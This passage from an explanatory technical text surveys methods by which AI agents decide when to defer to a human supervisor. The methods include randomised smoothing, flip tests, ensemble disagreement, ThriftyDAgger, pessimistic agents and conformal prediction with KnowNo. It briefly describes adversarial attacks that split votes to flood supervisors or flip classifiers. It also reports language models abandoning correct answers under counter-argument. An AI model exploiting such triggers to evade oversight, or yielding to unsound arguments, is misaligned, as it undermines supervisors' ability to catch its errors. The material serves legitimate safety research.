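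Using the shortest distance as a reason to call a human has another problem. The shortest route to the boundary is often a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. An attacker could produce that pattern, but a dusty lens or a flickering lamp almost certainly would not. In a plant without attackers, the robot's response to ordinary variation is probably more informative than the shortest distance.

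### Randomised smoothing

An agent can also add random noise to the input and measure how often the answer changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses this to calculate a guaranteed distance. The method makes many copies of the input, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The smoothed agent takes the action that the model chooses most often.

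Suppose there are two options and a share p of noisy copies leads to the winning one. No change to the input smaller than R can then alter the smoothed agent's choice, where

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the off-switch formula, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64 when 90% of the copies agree and about 0.06 when 55% do. For images whose colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can change one value from darkest to brightest, or a thousand values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

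To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the model whose decision a push could change most easily, among all models with the same p. That model has a straight boundary at right angles to the push. If 90% of the noisy copies land on one side of such a boundary, the input must be Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, standard deviations of noise away from it. A push of size d moves the input d/σ standard deviations closer and leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies on the original side. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, for example, a push of 0.5 would reduce a 90% majority to 61% in this worst case. With more than two options, the formula becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ is the winner's share and p₂ is the runner-up's.

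The method needs no gradients or assumptions about how the model works. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed agent, so the robot would have to act on the majority vote instead of its original answer. Noise also makes the vote less accurate. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, even though the researchers had trained the networks on noisy images.

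Certifying a distance also takes computing time. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and use a cautious lower bound. With 100,000 copies, this took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware. Certifying a distance of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about that many copies, even if they all agree. A majority vote without a certified distance takes much less time: 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

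The procedure that needs less computation has its own trigger. It declines to answer if the vote is too close for a statistical test to settle. At an error rate of 0.1%, a two-way split of 100 copies has to be at least 67 to 33, while with 10,000 copies a split of about 52% to 48% is enough. On ImageNet, the procedure declined 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The number of copies therefore acts as a hidden threshold. If each refusal were sent to a human supervisor, an engineer could cut the requests by more than 90% by going from 100 copies to 10,000, without making the model any better.

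Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could adjust an image until the noisy copies split almost evenly, which would make the procedure decline often. In a handover system, an attacker could use this to flood the supervisor with requests.

### Flip tests

Bell-curve noise suits pixels, but not loan applications or written instructions. A flip test is a looser version of the same idea that works on any input. The agent makes several slightly altered copies of the input and counts how often its chosen action changes.

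For the pizza box, the engineers would first choose the changes, perhaps dimming or brightening the photograph by up to 10%, moving the frame by a few pixels and rotating it by up to five degrees. The system then makes 20 altered photographs and scores each one. Suppose "recycle" wins 13 times and "landfill" 7 times. The flip rate is 7/20, or 35%, and if the plant has set its threshold at 20%, the trigger fires and the supervisor gets a request. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

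Twenty reruns give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, seven flips are compatible with a true flip rate of about 15% to 59%, and zero flips with a rate of up to 14%. A plant needs hundreds of reruns per item to reliably tell a 15% flip rate from a 25% one, which takes little computation for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model.

It also helps to rerun the decision with no changes. The sorting robot's model gives the same scores every time, but many language-model agents give varying answers to the same input. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that most deployed agents are inconsistent when reproducing a flagged transaction decision from identical inputs. The tests covered more than 4,700 runs with seven models, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If an agent changes its answer in 10% of plain reruns, a 12% flip rate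 after rewording is very weak evidence that the rewording had an effect. Khatchadourian also found no detectable correlation between repeating a decision and getting it right, so a low flip rate is weak evidence that the agent is correct.

The meaning of a flip depends on the change that caused it. If the model would recycle a pizza box but sends it to landfill when the photograph is slightly darker, the model has a fault, because lighting doesn't affect whether the box is greasy. The supervisor can sort that one box, but the problem will recur until an engineer retrains the model or fixes the lighting.

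If the engineers instead edit the photograph to make the stain 5% larger, a flip may be correct, because the plant rejects greasy cardboard. Such a flip shows that the case is close, and a supervisor's judgement might help. When the change is this relevant, a decision that doesn't flip can also reveal a fault. If the robot still chooses "recycle" when the edited photograph shows grease covering the whole lid, it isn't using the evidence it is supposed to use.

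A trigger that counts both kinds of flip together will therefore send the supervisor some problems that the engineers should handle. The system could avoid this by counting the two kinds separately.

The distinction is harder to keep with text. *iFlip* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a passage over several rounds until a classifier changes its label. More rounds flipped more labels but moved the text further from the original, and similarity fell faster after the fourth round. At some point the method is testing a different case rather than a small change to the original.

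Arguments are even harder to classify because an agent should yield to good ones and resist bad ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how often models abandon initially correct answers when the only new input is a counter-argument. Seven leading language models differed greatly in how often they did so, and their ordinary accuracy scores did not capture these differences. Models yielded more often when the argument was attributed to themselves, although the attribution should have no bearing on whether the argument is good.

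### Credit applications

A trigger can also be unstable. If a trivial change to a loan application determines whether a human looks at it, two nearly identical applicants get different treatment, even if the agent would have approved both.

*Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* (2026) tests a system in which a language model assesses credit applications and its self-reported uncertainty determines which ones go to a human reviewer. The experiment used 300 synthetic applications and four kinds of perturbation, from weak to adversarial. At a threshold of 0.5, routing by self-reported uncertainty gave a 69% lower flip rate than simple heuristic rules that sent a comparable share of applications to review.

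The flip rate here most likely measures changes in routing, meaning whether an application goes to a human, rather than changes in the credit decision itself. The study's stated aim is a controllable handoff between agent and human, and explicitly not calibration. The result therefore concerns consistency and doesn't show that the reviewers received the applications the agent would have got wrong. For example, a rule that sent every applicant whose surname begins with A to K to a human would have a flip rate of zero under any change that left the names alone, but it would be useless for catching the agent's errors.

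DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) examined language models' estimates of their own chance of being right in five areas, including loan approval, and found them miscalibrated in ways that differed from model to model. A lender's trigger could therefore consistently send the same applications to humans and still send the wrong ones. Comparing its choices with actual loan outcomes would show whether this happens, but synthetic applicants have no loan outcomes.

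### Adding the stakes

None of these measures accounts for how much a mistake would matter. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) pairs a search for nearby decision boundaries with an estimate of the stakes. The paper demonstrates this on Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player steers a ship past obstacles and shoots at targets.

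Their boundary search alters the picture on the screen until the agent would choose a different move, then shows the alteration to a human. In one scene, the agent moved right to avoid an obstacle on its left. To make it move left, the search had to shift the obstacle to the right, which suggests that the agent was reacting to the obstacle, as it should. The researchers first trained the agent to be less sensitive to tiny changes so that the search would produce meaningful pictures. After this training, the changes needed to alter its behaviour were 1.81 times as large, while its average score fell only slightly, from 9,274 to 9,135.

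Some alterations were less reassuring. In another scene, the search strengthened the agent's preference for moving left by changing the sector number printed on the screen. As with the lamp in the recycling plant, a detail that probably shouldn't matter was affecting the decision.

The second part, criticality, is the reward that the agent can expect to lose by making a given number of mistakes from a given moment. To measure it, the researchers run the game forward from that moment, then run it again many times with random moves in place of the agent's first few, and average the loss. This is too slow to do during play, so the live system instead computes the gap between the expected rewards of the best and worst moves, much like the gap Torrey and Taylor used to time their teacher's advice. It then uses a table built from earlier games to convert this gap into a safety margin, which is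 the number of random moves the agent could make before the loss is likely to exceed a limit the user sets.

Two of the published scenes show how far the stakes can diverge from the closeness of the choice:

| Scene | Agent's preference | Gap between best and worst move | Loss limit at which the agent can afford four random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing threatening nearby | Left 52%, right 48% | 2.95 | 101 points |
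| Obstacle approaching from the left | Left 3%, right 97% | 23.4 | 220 points |

A margin trigger would call a human only for the first scene, and a criticality trigger only for the second. In earlier work on the same game, the researchers found that looking at only the 5% of moments with the lowest safety margins could prevent 47% of the agent's losses. That is an efficient use of a reviewer's time if the reviewer knows the right move, an assumption the 47% figure seems to depend on.

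Criticality has the opposite weakness, since it can be high even when the agent is certain what to do. Of the paper's four scenes, the one with the highest criticality was also the one where the agent was most certain, at 99.9% for moving left with an obstacle coming from the right. A human called to that scene would almost certainly have agreed with the agent. Woods and colleagues give the human both kinds of information but do not merge them into a single rule. They present the scenes as case studies and leave trials with human users for later.

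### Confidence far from the training data

All the measures above rely on one model, which can be as confident about unfamiliar things as the sorting robot was about the e-cigarette. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a large and common family of neural networks built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some answer as close to 100% as one likes.

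This happens because a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one its raw scores change at constant rates. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends forever and stays there. From then on, the fastest-growing score pulls steadily ahead of the others. For example, if two classes start with tied scores and the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it reaches 5 after ten units and 10 after twenty, which softmax turns into confidences of 99.3% and 99.995%. Raising the softmax temperature only means the input has to move further to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues note that a reject option doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is too high to trigger it.

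Colour values have limits, so real photographs can't move outwards forever and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The researchers therefore tested what happens within those limits by training a network on CIFAR-10, whose categories are animals and vehicles, and showing it other kinds of images. Its average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on blurred random noise, compared with 95% on new photographs of animals and vehicles. A trigger set to stop the least confident 5% of the animal and vehicle photographs would have stopped only 22% of the house numbers and 18% of the noise.

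Hein and colleagues partly fixed the problem by changing the training. They added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the variation that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. This did not reduce the network's accuracy on its original task. On inputs that looked nothing like the training photographs, its average confidence fell to 26% for house numbers and to 10% for noise, the value for an even split across the ten categories. But on CIFAR-100, which contains similar-looking photographs of other kinds of objects, it stayed at 76%, the same as with ordinary training.

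The e-cigarette is a case of the second kind, and measuring distance or counting flips wouldn't necessarily help. In an outer region of a ReLU network, the score gap keeps growing while its gradient stays the same, so the estimated distance to the boundary also grows, and small changes to the input don't flip the label. Given twenty slightly darker or rotated photographs of the e-cigarette, the robot will probably classify them all as shampoo bottles.

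## What does disagreement between several models reveal?

Separately trained models usually agree on items that resemble their training data, because the data largely determine the answer. On an item unlike the data, such as the e-cigarette, each model's answer depends partly on chance details of its training, so the models may disagree. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the actions that several such models propose in the same situation. A trigger can hand control to a human when this spread gets too large.

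Comparing models only works if they differ, and resampling is a common way to make them differ. For each model, engineers draw 10,000 photographs at random from a training set of 10,000, putting each photograph back before the next draw. Some photographs appear several times in a model's sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. Each neural network also starts from its own random settings.

If an action is a number, such as a gripper's speed, the spread is easy to calculate. When K models propose the actions a₁ to a_K, the average action ā and the variance σ² are

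ā = (1/K) Σ aₖ and σ² = (1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)²

Suppose five models each output a speed for a robot. Speeds of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres per second have a variance of 0.4. Speeds of −20, −18, 0, 18 and 20 have a variance of about 290, and their average is zero, which only one of the models output. Most robot actions have several components, such as movement in three directions and a grip. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates the variance of each component and takes the average.

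### Five models at the sorting belt

Suppose the recycling plant replaces its single model with five, and they score "recycle" as follows. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| | Greasy pizza box | E-cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for "recycle" | 0.55, 0.52, 0.58, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.85, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Entropy of the average score | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
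| Average entropy of each model's score | 0.99 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0.001 bits | 0.67 bits |

A margin trigger applied to the average score would treat the pizza box and the e-cigarette alike. But all five models score the pizza box close to the boundary, which suggests that it is ambiguous, while their scores for the e-cigarette are confident but conflicting, which suggests that it is unfamiliar. A trigger that fired when the standard deviation of the five scores exceeded 0.20 would send only the e-cigarette to the supervisor.

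The last three rows use a formula from *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that splits the entropy of the average score into the uncertainty within each model and the uncertainty created by disagreement between them. The paper does not claim that the disagreement term is a calibrated probability of error, so an engineer can't use it directly as p in Chow's rule.

With numerical actions, models may not disagree at all when a situation is ambiguous. If teachers pass Chernova and Veloso's obstacle on either side at random, a network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average of their demonstrations, which is to drive straight ahead. Five such networks could all learn this average, and the variance between their actions would be close to zero as they steered into the obstacle. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) assumes, like most work on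 learning from demonstrations, that the expert has one main way of acting in each situation.

An ensemble can be more varied than a set of near-copies of one network. Researchers have also compared two separately built driving systems, and several differently worded prompts to one language model.

### EnsembleDAgger

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a training method in which a robot practises a task, an expert supplies the right action for the situations that come up, and the robot retrains on the growing dataset. A variant called SafeDAgger lets the robot act only if its action is close enough to the expert's. Menda and colleagues later called this the discrepancy rule and added a "doubt rule", which also requires the variance of the ensemble's actions to be below a threshold. If either test fails, the expert acts. Only the doubt rule can trigger a call to an absent human, because computing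 the discrepancy requires knowing what the human would do.

One experiment compared the rules on a simulated pendulum, using an ensemble of ten networks. Both rules let the robot act in the same share of all possible pendulum states. The doubt rule let it act in states near those the expert had already demonstrated, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered states, including some unfamiliar and often dangerous ones where its action matched the expert's by chance.

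On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule trained a better robot than the discrepancy rule for the same loss of performance during training. Using both rules together always made training safer, measured by the joint score of robot and expert, but it improved the trained robot at only one of the settings tested, and only slightly.

The doubt rule uses familiarity as a substitute for safety. Menda and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts avoid danger, so dangerous states are rare in the demonstrations. They concede that the assumption fails at a bottleneck, where the expert must pass close to danger every time to finish the task.

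### ThriftyDAgger's rule

Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger with bottlenecks in mind. One of their examples is a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. After a hundred demonstrations the situation is familiar and the networks may agree closely, but a small error could still hurt someone. The researchers therefore added an estimate of risk, and the complete rule is:

- The human takes over if the ensemble's variance is above one threshold or the risk is above another.
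- The robot resumes when the squared difference between its action and the human's is below a threshold and the risk is also low.

A separate network estimates risk by predicting the probability that the robot will finish the task if it takes its proposed action and then carries on alone. The risk is one minus this probability. The network learns from records of the robot's and the human's actions, in which the states that count as success are marked. Its estimates are reliable only in situations similar to those in the records, so the rule uses them only where the variance is low.

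The user sets how often the robot may request help, such as in 1% of time steps. The system then sets the variance and risk thresholds for calling the human at the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. The risk threshold for returning control is much stricter, at the median. This keeps the human in control for longer, so that the robot doesn't request help again a moment later. The researchers also tested this benefit with ten people, who each supervised three robots.

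### The peg-insertion results

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Gripping the ring and placing it are both bottlenecks. Every interactive method started from the same 30 human demonstrations and trained for 10,000 time steps, while a human helped through a keyboard. Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with each half of its trigger removed in turn, and also compared it with three other methods. They used a version of SafeDAgger that predicts the discrepancy, so that it can call a human who isn't watching. LazyDAgger does the same but has a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. In HG-DAgger, the human watches and decides when to step in.

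| Training method | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Handovers in those 20 trials | Human actions in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 | not tested | not tested | 4,004 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 81 | 4,227 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 30 | 3,683 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 23 | 4,392 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 30 | 3,623 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty (variance) | 49 | 12 | 12 | 5,242 |
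| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 27 | 6,840 |

The full rule produced the best robot, but it also used the most human teaching. Excluding the 2,687 actions from the initial demonstrations, which are included in each interactive total, the full rule collected 4,153 new human actions, more than four times the 936 collected without the risk test. Some of its advantage may come from more teaching instead of better-timed teaching. But the amount of teaching can't explain all the differences between the robots, because the version without the variance test collected more new actions than HG-DAgger and still produced a worse robot.

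Both reduced versions succeeded in 49% of trials without help. With help, the version that asked on variance alone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while the version that asked on risk alone succeeded in only 12 of 20 but made fewer than half as many requests. The difference between 18 and 20 successes could easily be chance. In this task, adding risk clearly went with a better-trained robot, but there is little evidence that it improved the choice of when to ask after training.

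Removing variance also reduced success more than removing risk did in a harder simulated task, stacking one block on another. The robot succeeded alone in 52 of 100 trials with the full rule, 31 without risk and 8 without variance. With HG-DAgger, which relies on a human watching constantly, it succeeded in 56, so the automatic trigger did about as well. In a test on a physical surgical robot, which had to route a cable around four pegs, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger and 10 with HG-DAgger. With human help, it succeeded in all 15 under both methods.

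### Can asking guarantee safety?

Several theorists have identified conditions under which an agent that asks for help will almost certainly avoid disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. The agent selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It rates each plan by the lowest reward that any selected model predicts, then picks the plan with the highest rating. If four of five selected models predict a reward of 10 for a plan and the fifth predicts 0, the agent rates the plan 0.

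To decide whether to defer to its human mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if that amount exceeds its own worst-case rating by more than a random positive amount, or if its own rating is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause something that has never happened before.

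To illustrate the proof with the sorting plant, suppose nobody has ever put a lithium battery through the baler. A model in which the world behaves normally until that happens, then yields no reward ever after, fits the evidence exactly as well as the true model, so observation can't rule it out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this model on its list, crushing a battery has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask. This works even if the designers never thought of battery fires. But the agent needs the true model among its candidates, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

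*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar pessimism to an agent that copies a human, and the result closely resembles an ensemble trigger. For each action, the agent takes the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the human assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the human with the probability left over. If the plant's five models were the leading ones, the minimums for the pizza box would be 0.52 for "recycle" and 0.42 for "landfill", so the agent would ask 6% of the time. For the e-cigarette they would be 0.01 and 0.04, so it would ask 95% of the time. When all the models share a near-tie, the agent therefore almost never asks, and picks at random in roughly the proportions the human would.

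They tested this on a simulated travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the human. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the agent asked the human an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The proven limit on requests is far too loose to predict such a low number. If all the candidate models start out equally probable, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubed request probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. It does guarantee that requests become rarer if the true human policy is among the candidates, an assumption the researchers admit is often unrealistic.

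*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use probabilities over models. It defines the agent's success as the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a low average risk can still make catastrophe likely over many steps. A 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

The first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one region doesn't tell the agent what is safe in another. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most regions.

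Plaut and colleagues get a better result when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn. They give an algorithm whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero and whose total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. They also assume local generalisation, which means that if the agent takes an action the mentor chose in a different situation, the loss of safety compared with the mentor's own choice is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Apart from occasional random requests for learning, the agent asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

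Suppose two almost identical situations lie on opposite sides of the mentor's decision boundary, so the mentor acts differently in each. Under local generalisation, using the mentor's answer from one situation in the other is nearly harmless, so the algorithm does not need to measure how close a situation is to the boundary.

The assumption would fail at the sorting plant if the buyer refused any truckload with more than a fixed amount of grease, because one more drop could cost 1,000 euros. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) answers this kind of objection with the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the X-rays would not treat them as similar. This is reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on a similarity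 measure that already reflects what is dangerous. An agent that measured the e-cigarette as close to a shampoo bottle would not ask about it.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor when mistakes can be permanent. The number of requests to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of decisions, but only slightly so if it takes many numbers to describe a situation, such as the thousands in a photograph. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million decisions is about 32,000 requests if one number describes each situation and about 530,000 if ten do.

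### When the models are wrong together

An ensemble can detect a mistake only if at least one of its models doesn't make it. Suppose each of the plant's five models is wrong about 5% of items. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together about once in 3.2 million items. If a fault in the shared training photographs caused two-fifths of each model's mistakes, all five would be wrong together on at least one item in fifty, and with two options they would all choose the same wrong action. (These numbers are illustrative.)

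Resampling can't fill a gap in the original data. If the original photographs include no e-cigarettes, none of the resampled sets will either, and all five models may confidently repeat the single model's mistake. The 2016 paper *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* gives a real example, in which networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike digits, but agreed most about "I", which looks like a 1.

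*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) finds that disagreement between networks trained on ImageNet-sized datasets is not a useful sign that an image is unfamiliar. Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks did. According to the paper, this is because each network makes different errors in separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and combining the networks cancels some of those errors. An engineer might therefore do better to average the networks' individual scores for how unfamiliar an image is than to measure how much their answers differ.

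Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and finds substantial agreement even when both models are wrong. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Agreement on errors was higher for models with the same developer, the same underlying architecture or similar sizes, so using models from different developers should help. But agreement on errors was also higher for more accurate models, so although these models make fewer mistakes, disagreement may reveal a smaller share of them.

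*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) offers a partial remedy by measuring how often each pair of models errs together and replacing the models that share the most errors. This method can find shared mistakes only around the inputs that the engineers think to test. The plant could also leave a known category, such as aerosol cans, out of the training data and check whether the models disagree about those items, which would at least show whether the trigger can detect one kind of unfamiliar item.

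### Computing cost

The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size, so five models need about five times as much as one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation or storage. ThriftyDAgger's networks for peg insertion had only two hidden layers of 256 units each, so five of them needed little computation. Running five large language models would take considerable computation at every step.

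Small ensembles also measure disagreement imprecisely. If the proposals follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five models, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Menda and colleagues still cut their ensemble from ten networks to five for HalfCheetah to save simulation time.

An alternative to training several networks is to train one and run it several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout. This saves training and storage, but every decision still takes several runs. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) used dropout in *DropoutDAgger*, an earlier version of their method. They later compared the two techniques on a simple curve with eight data points. The ensembles' uncertainty looked more like that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method whose uncertainty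 grows away from the data, and they switched to ensembles.

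## What does a conformal trigger guarantee?

A plant manager who sets a trigger at a margin of 0.20, or at a standard deviation of 0.20 between five models, doesn't know how many mistakes the trigger will miss. With a statistical method called conformal prediction, the manager instead picks an acceptable error rate, and the method calculates the threshold from past cases with known answers. For each new case, it produces a prediction set, the list of options it can't rule out at that error rate. The agent acts if the set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks a human.

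*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering conformal prediction in the 1990s. Robot researchers mostly use a version called split conformal prediction, which leaves the trained model unchanged and needs only some labelled cases that were not used to train it.

### From nineteen cases to a cutoff

Suppose the sorting plant has gone back to one model and two chutes, and the manager wants the prediction set to contain the right option for 90% of items. This share is called the coverage. (The numbers are illustrative.)

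1. Staff collect 19 items and record the right chute for each.
2. They score each item as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. A tin can that the model correctly put at 0.98 for "recycle" scores 0.02. A milk carton that also belongs in recycling, but for which the model gave "recycle" only 0.40, scores 0.60.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α the error rate. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
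4. For a new item, the prediction set contains every option for which 1 minus the confidence is at most 0.70. In other words, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30.
5. The robot acts if the set holds exactly one option, and asks if it doesn't.

The prediction set for the greasy pizza box, with 0.55 for "recycle" and 0.45 for "landfill", contains both options, so the system asks a human for help. The set for the tin can contains only "recycle", so the system doesn't ask.

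Counting the possible ranks shows why the 18th score is the right one. Adding the new item's score, which nobody knows yet, to the other 19 gives 20 scores. If the 20 items are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new item's score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ranking. The prediction set misses the right answer only if that score comes 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20. This holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated or makes no sense at all.

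With two options, the result is a margin trigger. Both options enter the set exactly when the less favoured one has a confidence of at least 0.30, which means the favourite has at most 0.70 and the margin is at most 0.40. Calibration has replaced the manager's guessed threshold of 0.20 with 0.40. The costs in Chow's rule can still affect the trigger only through the manager's choice of error rate.

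With three or more options, the two triggers can give different results, because the conformal trigger depends on whether a second option's confidence reaches 0.30. The musical greeting card from the three-chute example had confidences of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. If calibration with three chutes also gave a cutoff of 0.70, the card's set would contain only "recycle", and the robot would act on a choice that has a 55% chance of being wrong. A margin trigger set at 0.40 would have made the robot ask for help, because the top two confidences differ by only 0.17.

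A low cutoff can leave the set empty. Suppose the model improves and the 18th smallest score falls to 0.30, so that an option needs a confidence of 0.70. Neither option for the greasy pizza box reaches that, so the set is empty. The robot still asks, because it acts alone only when the set holds exactly one option. In *ENCP*, a study of agents that follow written directions through buildings, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) instead put the option with the highest confidence into an empty set and let the agent act. Both choices are defensible. With two options, a cutoff below 0.5 means that the model gave the right answer the higher confidence in at least 18 of the 19 calibration cases, so the robot would meet the 90% target without asking anyone. Asking when the set is empty can raise accuracy above that target.

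A lower target error rate requires more cases. With 19 cases and a 1% target, the formula sets the cutoff at the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist. The cutoff then becomes infinite, every option enters every set, and the robot asks about everything. A finite cutoff at a 1% error rate requires at least 99 cases.

### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with language models. Their system is KnowNo, the planner mentioned earlier. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

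The language model writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The model then answers with a single letter, and the system uses its probabilities for the five letters as confidences. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When they used sentence probabilities instead, requests for human help rose from 18% to 32% of trials in the least ambiguous of three simulated settings, and from 79% to 100% in the setting where the options varied most in length.

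Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. A large calibration set helps because the 90% in the sorting example is also an average over all the calibration sets the staff could have collected. If many plants each calibrated on 19 items, about one in twelve would draw an unlucky set and get a cutoff with a true coverage below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly than their target, so that 99 out of 100 possible calibration sets would meet it. With 400 scenarios, they would calibrate for a failure rate of about 11% to keep the true rate within a 15% limit.

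A guarantee for each step is weaker when applied to a whole task. If each of ten prediction sets independently had a 90% chance of containing the right step, all ten would do so only 35% of the time. Steps within a task also depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as one case. They run through each calibration task with the correct actions and subtract the model's lowest confidence in any correct step from 1. If the confidences were 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They set the cutoff from these task scores, and the robot applies it at every step. All the right steps of a new task are in their sets exactly when the lowest of their confidences is high enough, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

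They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, uses the same confidences without calibrating them. It adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold in simulation so that both methods would plan equally well, then ran 50 trials of each on the real arm.

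| | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with a request | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with at least one request | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Calibration removed about a fifth of the requests, but the arm still asked at more than half of its steps and finished only four trials in fifty without help. Simple Set did much worse without tuning, asking at 87% of steps when its threshold was set to the 75% target.

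In simulation, Ren and colleagues also tried a kind of ensemble, in which the same language model answered 20 prompts containing different worked examples and each answer counted as a vote. This gave high success with few requests for help when the permitted error rate was fairly high. But it needed 20 times as much inference, and in some scenarios none of the 20 prompts led to the right option. That option then had an estimated probability of zero and could never enter the prediction set, so beyond a certain point extra requests stopped improving success. Asking the model whether it was certain worked well at some success levels, but users had no way to choose the level.

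### Teams of robots

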